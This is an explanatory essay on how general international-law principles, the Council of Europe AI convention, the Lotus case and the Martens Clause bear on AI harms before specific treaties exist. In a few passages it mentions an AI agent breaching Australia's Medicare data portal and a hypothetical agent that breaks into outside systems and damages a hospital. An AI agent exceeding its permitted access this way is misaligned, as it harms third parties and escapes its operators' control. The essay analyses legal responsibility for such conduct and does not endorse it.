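# How general legal principles apply to AI before specific rules exist

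## Which AI treaties exist and what law applies without them

International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding between them, and they wrote almost none of it with artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) from the American company OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No AI treaty governs the United States' obligations to Australia before or after that breach.

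States have drawn up one general treaty on AI. It is not yet in force, it leaves out national defence, and it lets each government decide how to deal with private companies. States' obligations on AI under international law therefore now come mostly from older and broader rules.

### The Council of Europe convention

The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union (EU). Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Australia, took part in the negotiations as observers. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024), and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

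Each party to the treaty must adopt or maintain measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate". Parties must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But in the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) disclaimed any intention to create new human rights obligations, and the words "adopt or maintain" mean that a state can comply through laws it already has. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty design for AI, José Jaime Villalobos and Maas consider the obligations mostly redundant with established international rules.

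The treatment of companies was the most criticised part of the text, and perhaps the most contested. Under Article 3, a party must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, it need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The drafters accepted in the explanatory report that such measures might be administrative or even voluntary, so a government could try to meet this binding duty without passing any law.

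The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists only three declarations. Norway chose to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation that already binds companies on the European market. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The United States, home to OpenAI and several of its main rivals, has not declared a choice and need not until it ratifies.

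The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had always held that the treaty should cover private actors. According to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, a report by the AI policy group CAIDP, the Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Vladislava Stoyanova links the treaty's treatment of the two groups to the setting in which states negotiated it.

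Article 3 also contains three exemptions:

- **National defence** lies outside the convention altogether.
- **National security** activities are optional: a party need not apply the convention to them, whoever carries them out, so a private contractor can benefit too. A system with both security and civilian uses stays within scope for its civilian uses.
- **Research and development** on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that reaches real people's data during a test might therefore bring its developer's work back within scope.

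*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticises the security exemption as "blanket". SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the wording of the principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that it put their legal certainty and enforceability in serious question. The criticism is fair as to the convention itself, but other law still applies to the exempted activities. Security work must comply with international law, including human rights law, to qualify for the exemption. The drafters added in the explanatory report that international law continues to cover military AI. They left both fields to the general rules. Autonomous weapons also have their own negotiating track, which came before a weapons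 conference in November 2026.

The treaty's enforcement is light. Parties set up domestic oversight bodies and report on their own compliance within two years of joining. If parties disagree about what the treaty means, Article 29 directs them to negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice, and gives no court automatic jurisdiction.

Even these duties are not yet in force. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but signatories to a treaty of this kind become parties only when they ratify it. As of 23 October 2026, the date of the latest party table, only the EU had ratified, on 15 May at a ministerial session of the Council of Europe in Chișinău (Council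 of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the organisation, so the convention still needed all three member-state ratifications. Even if four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

The convention would not settle the Australian case either. Australia has not signed it, and it contains no rule on compensation between states. Its duties concern how each party governs AI with respect to rights and institutions.

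### Resolutions and declarations that do not bind

Most of what governments have agreed on AI is soft law, meaning norms that states or companies endorse without being legally bound. The UN General Assembly passed two major resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the one on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and China led the one on helping countries build AI capacity. The Assembly can only recommend action to states on such matters, so its AI resolutions create no legal duties.

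The declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) are not legally binding either. Nor are the AI recommendations of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) from 2019 and UNESCO from 2021, or the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers.

Soft law can still matter in court. The Council of Europe convention takes its definition of an AI system from a non-binding OECD text. Simon Chesterman (2021) notes in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that industry standards can also help to show what counts as "reasonable" conduct when a court decides whether someone is liable for harm. Ignoring a widely endorsed safety practice would not break a treaty, but it might make it harder for a state or company to argue that it had taken proper care.

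### Why treaties lag behind technology

States are formally equal, so a majority cannot impose a treaty on the rest. Negotiators therefore look for wording that everyone can accept, which, as Chesterman notes, lowers standards to what the most reluctant states will agree to and can take years or decades. Emerging technology adds a difficulty known as the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to shape early, when nobody knows enough about its effects to write good rules, and by the time those effects are clear it is entrenched.

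The last stage alone, from signature to entry into force, can vary widely in length, judging by the dates that Chesterman and Villalobos and Maas give for other treaties.

| Treaty | Concluded or opened | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Liability Convention | 29 March 1972 | 1 September 1972 | 5 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
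| UN climate change convention | 9 May 1992 | 21 March 1994 | 1 year 10 months |
| Vienna ozone convention | 22 March 1985 | 22 September 1988 | 3 years 6 months |
| Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights | 16 December 1966 | 3 January 1976 | 9 years |
| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | 23 May 1969 | 27 January 1980 | 10 years 8 months |
| Vienna convention on nuclear damage | 21 May 1963 | 12 November 1977 | 14 years 5 months |
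| Council of Europe AI convention | 5 September 2024 | Not in force | 2 years 3 months so far |

By this measure the AI convention is not unusually slow. However, the intervals exclude the negotiations and, for a framework convention, much of what comes afterwards. A framework convention sets broad duties first and leaves the detail to later agreements, usually called protocols. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement took effect eleven and twenty-two years after the climate convention they build on. The ozone treaties are an exception, since the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent convention. Chesterman's explanation is that global action is easiest when governments share a narrow goal. Governments could agree to protect the ozone layer from a known group of chemicals, but they do not agree on what AI is for or which parts of it to restrain.

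Changing a treaty can be as slow as making one. An amendment to the AI convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so a single government could hold up an update. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* also warns that states seeking consensus on a new AI treaty might weaken standards that already bind them. That risk is a reason to establish what existing law requires before negotiating a replacement, though it does not prove that existing law is enough.

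### The law that applies anyway

Binding rules come from three main sources, all listed in Article 38 of the statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. A *treaty* is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds the states that have joined it. *Customary international law* is unwritten and arises when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. It can bind a state that never signed anything on the subject. A *general principle of law* is one that the community of nations recognises, such as good faith.

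All of these sources can apply to AI without mentioning it. The ICJ has held that the prohibition on the use of force and the law of war cover all weapons, whatever the technology. The analysis in Just Security extends this reasoning to AI, on the grounds that most international rules are general enough for lawyers to interpret them for new circumstances. However, a general rule can apply beyond dispute and still give little guidance, depending largely on the type of duty it creates.

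An *obligation of result* requires a state to bring about a particular outcome. The explanatory report to the AI convention gives an example: a state may choose its own methods, but its domestic law must ultimately conform to its human rights obligations. An *obligation of conduct* requires a proper effort, and a bad result alone does not breach it. Suppose a government supervises an AI developer carefully, but one of the company's agents still damages a hospital abroad. The government may have done nothing wrong under an obligation of conduct, but it would have breached an obligation of result to prevent such damage.

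Holding a state responsible for an act also requires *attribution*, the legal step of treating the act as the state's own. The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN expert body that codifies and develops international law, completed its rules on state responsibility in 2001 after about half a century of work. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the acts of people or entities that exercise governmental authority, even when they exceed their powers or disobey instructions. It is also responsible for the acts of those under its direction or control. Chesterman reads these rules as covering an AI system that a government agency or its subcontractor uses, even if the system goes beyond what its operators intended.

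International law does not normally attribute a private company's conduct to its home state. This matters for AI because companies build most of the leading systems and international law mainly binds states. There are exceptions, notably international criminal law, which binds individuals directly. But most international duties apply to AI developers indirectly, through national legislation or, in the United States, through the AI laws of individual states such as California. A home state can still be responsible for failing to do enough to prevent the harm a company causes, even if the company's act is not attributed to the state.

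Three broad principles might fill some of the gaps in AI treaties. The *Martens Clause* is a treaty clause that keeps people in war under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no agreement covers their case. *Due diligence* is the care a state must take to prevent activities under its jurisdiction or control from harming others. *Precaution* is the idea that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm.

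The Martens Clause belongs to the law of war, so it does not cover a peacetime breach of a health database. Due diligence and precaution do apply in peacetime. Chesterman argues that when an AI system threatens harm across borders and no treaty applies, a state must exercise due diligence to prevent the harm and notify the affected states if it happens.

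## Whether silence in international law means permission

Chesterman's argument holds only if a state can owe a duty that no treaty spells out. A government accused of breaching such a duty can answer that no rule forbade what it did, so it was free to do it. Suppose again that an AI agent damages a hospital abroad, but this time the developer had warned its own government a month earlier that the agent kept breaking into outside systems during tests. The government did nothing, and no AI treaty binds the two states.

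Some lawyers would say the government wins, because international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Others would say the law has a gap here, and that a court may be unable to tell who is right. A third group holds that general principles of law close the gap, so the government may have broken the law.

### The Lotus case

The first view goes back to a collision on 2 August 1926, when the French mail steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean, killing eight Turkish people. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to 80 days in prison and a fine of £22. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for his conduct aboard a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International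 Justice, the ICJ's predecessor.

France argued that Turkey needed a rule authorising the trial, while Turkey argued that the trial was lawful as long as no rule prohibited it. In September 1927 the judges split six to six, and the President's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority reasoned that the rules binding states come from their own free will, and concluded: "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

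France had also pointed out that states rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions. The Court answered that such restraint creates custom only if states hold back because they believe the law obliges them to. Likewise, if few governments demand compensation for harm by foreign AI systems, that does not show they think the law denies it to them.

Later lawyers turned the majority's sentence into a general presumption that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. That is a broad principle to draw from a judgment about a Turkish court acting on Turkish soil. The same judgment contains the opposite presumption for conduct abroad: a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule permits it. The *Lotus* judgment might therefore help the injured state if a government agency had been running the agent that damaged the hospital. Even if a private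 company ran it, both states have an independence to protect, so a presumption that one government is free to leave its companies alone burdens the other state.

Several ICJ judges have since criticised the broad reading. In a 2002 case about an arrest warrant, Judges Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal called the *Lotus* passage the "high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations". In 2010 the ICJ asked only whether any rule prohibited Kosovo's declaration of independence, and advised that the declaration did not violate international law. Judge Simma objected that the Court had inferred permission from the lack of a prohibition. In his view, the law can tolerate an act, or be deliberately silent about it, without approving it. States also reversed the specific result of the *Lotus* case through treaties in 1958 and 1982, under which only the ship's flag state or the accused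 person's own state may prosecute after a collision on the high seas.

The Kosovo opinion shows that the presumption that silence means permission is still in use. The presumption is partly sound, because a state that alleges a breach must identify the obligation. But the inference from "no specific prohibition" to "no obligation at all" is weak.

### The question the ICJ could not answer

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Some governments relied on the *Lotus* case to argue that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. The Court found that it did not need to settle the point, because the nuclear-armed states accepted, or at least did not dispute, that the law of war restricted them.

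In its advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, the International Court of Justice found unanimously that no rule specifically authorised nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule prohibited them comprehensively and universally. It said their use would "generally" be contrary to the law of war, including the principles behind the Martens Clause. But it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on the paragraph of the opinion containing both of these statements, and the President, Mohammed Bedjaoui, carried it with his casting vote.

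Lawyers call such an outcome a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". The seven judges who voted against it did so for different reasons. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma thought the use of nuclear weapons was always unlawful, while Judge Higgins thought the Court had a duty to answer the question. The gap was also partly in the evidence, since the Court said it lacked the facts to judge whether a limited use of smaller weapons could ever comply with the law of war.

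The judges also disagreed about whether such a gap amounts to permission. Judge Guillaume argued that states remain free to act where the law gives no answer. Bedjaoui, whose vote had carried the paragraph, insisted that it should not be read as permitting nuclear weapons. Shahabuddeen went further and questioned whether the *Lotus* presumption could apply at all. He reasoned that the judges of 1927 had not imagined that one state might be able to destroy all the others, so their idea of sovereignty could not include a freedom to do so. His argument would apply to AI only if a system threatened harm on a comparable scale, and the damage to the hospital is plainly not on that scale.

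An advisory opinion can leave a question open because nobody wins or loses. In a lawsuit between two states, the state bringing the claim loses if it cannot establish an obligation, so a gap in the law has much the same effect as the *Lotus* presumption. The ILC's 1958 model rules for arbitration bar a tribunal from declining to decide because the law is silent or obscure. A state harmed by a foreign AI system therefore gains little from showing that the law is unsettled unless it can also identify a rule that the other state broke.

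### How general principles could supply the rule

Some of the jurists who drafted the statute of the first world court in 1920 feared that the court would have to turn cases away when neither treaty nor custom covered them. This was one reason for adding general principles to the statute's list of sources of law. But the statute does not explain how to recognise a general principle, and the International Law Commission took up that question in 2018. Custom can also fill gaps, sometimes quickly, as it did in early space law.

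The International Law Commission adopted the text of twelve draft conclusions on 27 April 2026 and finished the commentaries on 27 July (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). The conclusions are guidance and do not bind states. The Commission recommended that the General Assembly take note of them and annex them to a resolution (International Law Commission, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*). The Assembly's legal committee debated the Commission's work from 26 to 28 October (UN Sixth Committee, *Report of the International Law Commission*, 2026).

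The International Law Commission's *General principles of law* (2025) requires a general principle to be recognised by the "community of nations", a phrase it uses in place of "civilized nations" in the Statute of the International Court of Justice. The Commission's drafting committee had settled this wording a year earlier. Its chair, Mario Oyarzábal (2025), explained in his statement *General principles of law* that recognition comes primarily from states. International organisations may contribute, but the positions of campaign groups and other actors only provide context. On this approach, an AI company's safety pledge could not create a general principle, however many rivals copied it.

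The Commission accepts two kinds of general principle. Some derive from national legal systems, and lawyers identify them in two steps. They first look for a principle common to national laws and court decisions across the different regions of the world, then ask whether it is compatible with the international system. For the hospital, a lawyer might start from the idea that someone who knows of a danger under their control must take reasonable care to contain it. Finding that idea in many national laws would be laborious but perhaps not hard. The second step is less certain, because a rule made for neighbours under one government and its courts may not suit sovereign states.

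Other principles may form within the international legal system itself. The community of nations must have recognised such a principle as "intrinsic" to that system. Weinem (2026), in *Can International Law Form Its Own General Principles?*, takes this to mean that the principle must appear in various sources of international law and must reflect and regulate the system's basic features.

This is the disputed part of the Commission's work. Jalloh (2026), a member of the Commission, reports in *The International Law Commission's Seventy-Sixth (2025) Session* that a few states questioned whether such principles exist or asked for clarification. Some members thought the Commission was developing new law instead of recording existing law. In the Commission's May 2025 debate, one speaker objected that the examples given were really rules of treaty or custom. The principles of the United Nations,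 for instance, are in the UN Charter, which is a treaty.

Critics have reason to worry that such principles could become a short cut around the test for custom. Oyarzábal confirmed that a principle formed within the international system does not have to meet that test. An earlier proposal listed three ways to show that such a principle existed, including wide recognition in treaties. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog described a later version, built on the word "intrinsic", as narrower in scope but "methodologically opaquer". At the second reading, the drafting committee deleted a clause that had left room for other principles of this kind. It also left the details of the method to the commentary.

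Supporters answer that the category is as old as the statute. *General Principles of Law Formed Within the International Legal System* (2023), an article in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*, cites the position in 1920 and state practice before and since. It also finds the "intrinsic" test more restrictive than the test for principles taken from national law. Weinem, too, considers the Commission's approach convincing despite the objections. The dispute matters for AI because due diligence and precaution developed largely in dealings between states, so anyone presenting them as general principles would probably have to rely on the contested category.

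### Three ways a principle can work

Even an accepted principle can play a larger or smaller role in a legal argument. In *interpretive use*, it guides the reading of another rule. As a *standard of conduct*, it sets the level of care that another rule requires. As a *free-standing duty*, it binds without relying on another rule.

The Commission's conclusions allow for all of these. General principles can be a basis for "substantive rights and obligations", and they can be used to "interpret and complement" other rules. The drafting committee deliberately put the first function ahead of the second so that nobody would mistake general principles for mere aids to interpretation. The Commission is now studying due diligence as a separate topic. In its 2026 debate on that topic, Oyarzábal (2026) likewise distinguished due diligence as a standalone principle from due diligence as a standard of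 conduct attached to another obligation. He noted that courts and states already used similar language in the late nineteenth century.

The choice matters a great deal in the case of the damaged hospital. Suppose first that the Council of Europe's AI convention were in force between the two states, and that the host government had promised to deal with private companies through "other appropriate measures". The convention does not define "appropriate", but the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation let lawyers take account of other international law that applies between the parties. They could therefore use due diligence to argue that doing nothing for a month after a specific warning is not an appropriate measure. This interpretive use adds little to what the host state had already promised. The technique may extend beyond treaties. *General Principles of Law and the Interpretation of CIL*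 examines whether general principles can also guide the interpretation of customary rules.

Without the treaty, the injured state could turn to the no-harm rule, the duty of a state not to let its territory be used to cause significant harm to other states. Due diligence is the standard for judging whether a state has met that duty. The government that ignored the warning would struggle to escape responsibility, while one that investigated it and ordered the developer to suspend the agent might do so even if the agent got out anyway. The injured state must still show that the no-harm rule covers damage to data and computers, which is open to argument.

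If that argument fails, the injured state can rely only on a free-standing duty. It would have to claim that due diligence itself required the host government to act, whatever the type of harm, and prove that principle by the Commission's tests. The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 offers some precedent. The ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged British warships. The treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, so the Court relied on "certain general and well-recognized principles", among them a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others. It is less clear whether these were general principles in the statute's sense or simply custom. The ICJ has also very rarely referred to general principles of this kind, and then mainly on questions of procedure, as the UAE Mission to the UN observed in its comments to the Commission.

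### Whether states ever agreed to this

A government could accept every step so far and still object that it never consented. It can stay out of a treaty by not ratifying it, and can often avoid being bound by a customary rule by objecting consistently while the rule is forming, which makes it a "persistent objector". According to Jalloh, the member leading the Commission's work on general principles considered that the persistent objector rule does not apply to them. Some members wanted a separate conclusion on consent and persistent objectors, but the drafting committee did not pursue it. A state might therefore oppose a principle from the beginning and still be bound by it. The principle may also be so vague that the state learns what it required only when a court rules against it. Governments have spent years declining to accept specific duties on AI, so binding them through general principles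 could look like a way around the negotiations.

Every UN member is a party to the ICJ's statute and has thereby accepted general principles as a source of law. This is only a weak answer to the objection about consent, since a state can accept a source without accepting everything that someone later claims to find in it. A better answer is that the *Lotus* presumption is also a broad, unwritten principle, and the state whose hospital lost its records never agreed that its neighbour could ignore a warning. Some default has to apply when the law is silent, and either default binds one of the two states without its specific consent.

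Vagueness is also less of a problem when a government has done nothing at all. A court could rule against a government that did nothing after a direct warning without deciding how many tests an AI developer must run before release. It would have much more trouble ruling against a government that had required some testing but, according to its critics, too little.

The objection from consent is therefore weak when a principle is used to interpret a treaty, because the state has already accepted the treaty's open-ended wording. It is only a little stronger when a principle sets a standard of conduct under an established rule, but it is serious when a principle creates a free-standing duty. Stone Sweet and Andenas warn in *The Law and Politics of the General Principles of Law* that judges who develop principles expose gaps between what states have consented to and what states can control, and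 that these judges may undermine their own support. A court that imposed a new duty on the governments hosting the main AI developers would run that risk, and it would need strong evidence that states had recognised the principle.

States that dislike a general principle can agree on a different rule among themselves, because general principles do not outrank treaties or custom, and the more specific rule normally prevails in a conflict. They would have to write that rule, however, and an exemption from a single treaty, like the one for defence in the Council of Europe convention, would not be enough.

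## The Martens Clause and what courts have made of it

The Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties since 1899, protects people in war even where no agreement covers their case. An army therefore cannot justify using a new weapon merely by pointing out that no treaty mentions it. Lawyers still disagree about what else the clause does, especially whether its reference to "public conscience" can outlaw a weapon that neither treaties nor custom prohibit.

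### A compromise over resistance fighters

At the 1899 peace conference in The Hague, delegates drafting rules for war on land disagreed over how an occupying army should treat civilians who took up arms against it. The large military powers wanted to treat them as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom an army could execute, while smaller states wanted to recognise them as lawful combatants (Ticehurst, *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, 1997). Fyodor Martens, a law professor in the Russian delegation, read out a declaration that became the Martens Clause. Belgium's senior delegate, Auguste Beernaert, had opposed the two draft articles on who counted as a lawful fighter, but he said the declaration allowed him to vote for them.

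Belgium did not get the rule it wanted. The 1899 regulations recognised civilians who rose up against an approaching army only in territory the enemy had not yet occupied. Members of organised resistance movements under occupation did not gain a right to prisoner-of-war status, on certain conditions, until the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

For this reason many historians doubt that the clause had a humanitarian purpose. The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese called it a diplomatic ploy that gave the small powers "pie in the sky" or at best part of what they wanted. Giladi's *The enactment of irony* (2014) argues that the clause came to represent the opposite of its original use. Minai's *The Belgian Martens Clause* (2023) sorted 1,721 passages from the official minutes by theme and found that 30 drew attention to humanity or emphasised it. Minai also points out that Britain, a great power, backed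 Belgium, while the United States and France stayed out of the dispute.

The voting alignments do contradict the simple account of great powers against small ones. The count of passages is weaker evidence, because it shows that delegates had humanity in mind but not that they meant to make it a source of law. Minai concludes more narrowly that the 1899 clause was evidence of an existing customary right of people under occupation to fight back, and that lawyers should distinguish that clause from the modern one.

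States have repeated the clause in many later treaties. The most important modern version is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and governs wars between states.

| | Hague Convention II, 1899 | Additional Protocol I, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the treaty | Preamble | Article 1, paragraph 2 |
| Cases covered | Those outside the regulations, "until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued" | Those outside the Protocol and "other international agreements" |
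| Who is protected | "populations and belligerents" | "civilians and combatants" |
| First source | "usages established between civilized nations" | "established custom" |
| Second source | "laws of humanity" | "principles of humanity" |
| Third source | "requirements of the public conscience" | "dictates of public conscience" |

The clause's three sources hardly changed, but its opening did. In 1899 the clause was a stopgap until states wrote a more complete code. *The Modern Relevance of the Martens Clause* examines whether the clause still matters once they have done so. Russia told the ICJ in the 1990s that it does not, because the treaties of 1949 and 1977 had completed the code. That argument is hard to accept because both sets of treaties repeat the clause. The negotiators of 1977 also dropped the words about a more complete code and moved the clause from the preamble, where a 1973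 draft had put it, into a binding article.

### Three ways to read it

On the narrowest reading, the clause is a reminder that customary law still applies after states sign a treaty. Britain defended this view before the ICJ in the nuclear weapons case. It accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not make nuclear weapons lawful, but argued that anyone who called them unlawful had to find a customary rule against them. Without such a rule, it said, the conduct "must be permissible". On this reading, the clause prevents states from applying the *Lotus* presumption just because no treaty bans the conduct, but the presumption still applies if custom doesn't ban it either.

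Under a stronger reading of the Martens Clause, nobody may infer freedom of action from a gap in either treaty or custom. Paulina Rob, a researcher at the University of Cologne, describes this as a reverse *Lotus* principle in Articles of War's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* (2025), and notes that it leaves open what should fill the gap. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, took a related position in its 1987 commentary on the Additional Protocols, where it wrote that the clause prevents the assumption that whatever a treaty does not prohibit is allowed.

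On another reading, the clause is a guide to interpretation. When a rule of war is open to more than one meaning, lawyers should choose the one that fits humanity and public conscience. Cassese was the main defender of this reading, and the American jurist Theodor Meron reached similar conclusions. Cassese thought the clause also relaxes the test for custom, so that states' acceptance of a rule as law can count for more and their practice for less. Michael Salter, a British legal scholar, objected that a guide to interpretation is useless where there is no rule to interpret, which is the situation the clause describes.

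On the widest reading, the clause is an *independent source of law*, so the principles of humanity and public conscience can by themselves prohibit a weapon. Salter holds this view, and Ticehurst leans towards it. In the nuclear weapons proceedings, Nauru urged the judges to look for public conscience even in declarations by lawyers who held no government office. Australia argued that treaties and declarations proved nuclear weapons to be incompatible with public conscience.

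Much of this disagreement follows from who would lose control over the law. A state can help to block a customary rule by objecting to it, and the United States argued before the ICJ that no custom on nuclear weapons could form over the objections of the states that had them. States have no similar way to block the demands of public conscience. The philosopher Rob Sparrow observes on an ICRC blog that powerful states have typically preferred the narrow reading and human rights organisations the broad one. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood thought public conscience too vague to support a separate rule, which is a fair objection to any reading that lets it prohibit things directly. The objection has less force against the interpretive reading, because an existing rule already sets the outer limits.

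The ICRC left the Martens Clause out of its large 2005 study of customary humanitarian law because lawyers had not developed the clause "in sufficient detail". Rob asks whether a rule can be customary while its main content remains unclear.

### The Nuclear Weapons opinion

In its advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". It treated the clause as customary law, binding even on states that never joined Protocol I. It also cited the clause as affirming that humanitarian law, the modern name for the law of war, applies to nuclear weapons.

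The first statement is the one people quote in debates about AI, but the opinion does little to support it. The judges gave no example of a technology that the clause had brought under control without a specific rule. In their own history of weapons law, states instead used specific treaty rules to deal with exploding bullets, poison gas, biological weapons, undetectable fragments and landmines. The Court described this as the pattern for weapons of mass destruction "until now".

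The third statement settled little, since the nuclear-armed states had not disputed the point. Before it turned to the clause, the Court had already concluded that humanitarian law covers every kind of weapon, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". The clause only confirmed that conclusion, and it did not help the judges resolve the uncertainty that remained at the end of the opinion.

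In his dissent from the opinion of the International Court of Justice (1996), Judge Shahabuddeen argued that the Martens Clause does more than remind states of duties that exist elsewhere. The majority had found that the clause is a customary rule, and he reasoned that a rule must require something of states. If the clause were only a reminder, it would require nothing and so would not be a rule.

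In the clause, people "remain" under the protection of certain principles, which he took to imply that those principles already existed in 1899. The clause also lists custom separately from humanity and conscience. Custom can make law without the other two, so he thought it unlikely that a principle must satisfy all three, and concluded that humanity and conscience could each supply law as well. He cited Beernaert's vote as historical evidence. Customary law would have protected Belgians with or without the declaration, so he reasoned that Beernaert must have believed the declaration itself added protection.

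This last step is the weakest, because a delegate who wants to end a quarrel may accept words that leave the question open without believing that they settle it in his favour. The argument from the text is better, but it proves less than Shahabuddeen needed. A clause that guides judges in interpreting unclear rules also requires something of states, so one can reject the reminder reading without going further than Cassese's.

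This difference affected how the majority and Shahabuddeen used UN resolutions. The General Assembly had condemned nuclear weapons many times, and the majority examined whether these resolutions proved that states accepted a legal ban. It found that they did not, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained. For Shahabuddeen, the legal rule already existed in the clause, so the resolutions only had to serve as factual evidence of the public conscience. He relied on the Assembly's unanimous first resolution of January 1946, a disarmament document that it adopted by consensus in 1978, and a 1983 resolution, passed over some opposition, that condemned nuclear war as "contrary to human conscience and reason". He concluded that, on this evidence, the Court could have held that the clause prohibits nuclear weapons in all circumstances.

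On his reading, then, the clause would have decided the case, although he also had other arguments, including the ban on unnecessary suffering. He accepted that the practical effect of humanity and conscience varies over time, so that they might permit a method of warfare in one age and prohibit it in another. That lets the law keep up with new technology, but a weapon that an army bought lawfully could become unlawful without any state agreeing to a new rule.

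Shahabuddeen found support in the 1948 judgment of an American military tribunal at Nuremberg against executives of the Krupp industrial company. The judges called the clause "much more than a pious declaration" and a "legal yardstick" for cases that the written rules did not cover. But the tribunal convicted the executives of plunder and of exploiting forced labour, which written rules did cover. The wide reading has continued to appear mainly in dissents. The International Court of Justice (2016) dismissed the Marshall Islands' claims over nuclear disarmament without ruling on their substance. Judge Cançado Trindade's long dissent in that case has a section on the clause as an expression of what he called the *raison d'humanité*, and another rebutting the *Lotus* principle.

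### Kupreškić and the ban on reprisals

The clause played a larger part in a criminal trial. On 16 April 1993, Bosnian Croat forces attacked the village of Ahmići in central Bosnia and killed Muslim civilians in their homes. Six men stood trial before the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the ICTY. Part of the defence was that Muslims had committed similar attacks on Croats. The ICTY (2000) rejected that argument because the duty to spare civilians does not depend on how the enemy behaves. It then examined the law on reprisals, which are unlawful acts that one side commits to force the other to stop breaking the law.

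Cassese presided over the three-judge chamber, and its judgment follows his theory closely. The chamber held that humanity and public conscience are not independent sources of law, since international practice contradicts that idea, but that courts must refer to them whenever a rule of humanitarian law is not "sufficiently rigorous or precise". Its example was the duty to take precautions in attack, which leaves commanders much discretion. The chamber suggested that a long series of strikes on military targets, each harming some civilians and falling into a legal grey area, might together be unlawful. This was only an illustration, because the case itself concerned soldiers who went from house to house killing families, which was clearly unlawful.

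The judges reasoned more boldly about reprisals. Custom already prohibited reprisals against civilians in the enemy's hands. Protocol I extended the ban to civilians in combat zones, but the United States, France, India, Israel and several other countries had not joined it, so the judges asked whether the wider ban had also become custom. They admitted they could not find consistent state practice. But they held that, because of the Martens Clause, a rule could emerge from the demands of humanity and conscience "even where State practice is scant or inconsistent", provided that states accept it as necessary. As evidence they cited American and Dutch military manuals, a 1970 General Assembly resolution and the large number of states that had joined the Protocol. They also acknowledged contrary evidence, such as the 1958 British manual and a reservation on reprisals that Britain made in 1998.

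Here the clause changed a legal conclusion, since the ordinary test for custom would probably have produced the opposite answer. It is much less clear that it changed the verdict, because the killings were crimes under undisputed rules. Bosnia and Croatia had also both joined Protocol I in 1992, so the judges could have relied on a treaty ban if the conflict counted as international. An appeals chamber later acquitted three of the men because of problems with the evidence that were unrelated to the clause.

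The tribunal's reasoning in *Kupreškić* has not held up especially well. *Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals* argues that the tribunal decided for itself that the rule was valid rather than identifying an existing customary rule. The ICRC, which had good reason to welcome the result, concluded in its 2005 study that contrary practice made it difficult to say that such a rule had yet formed. Minai adds that judges tend to read their own theories into the clause, and Cassese is the obvious example. *Kupreškić* is therefore good authority for reading vague rules in favour of civilians, but less so for creating new rules.

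### The environment, cyber operations and space

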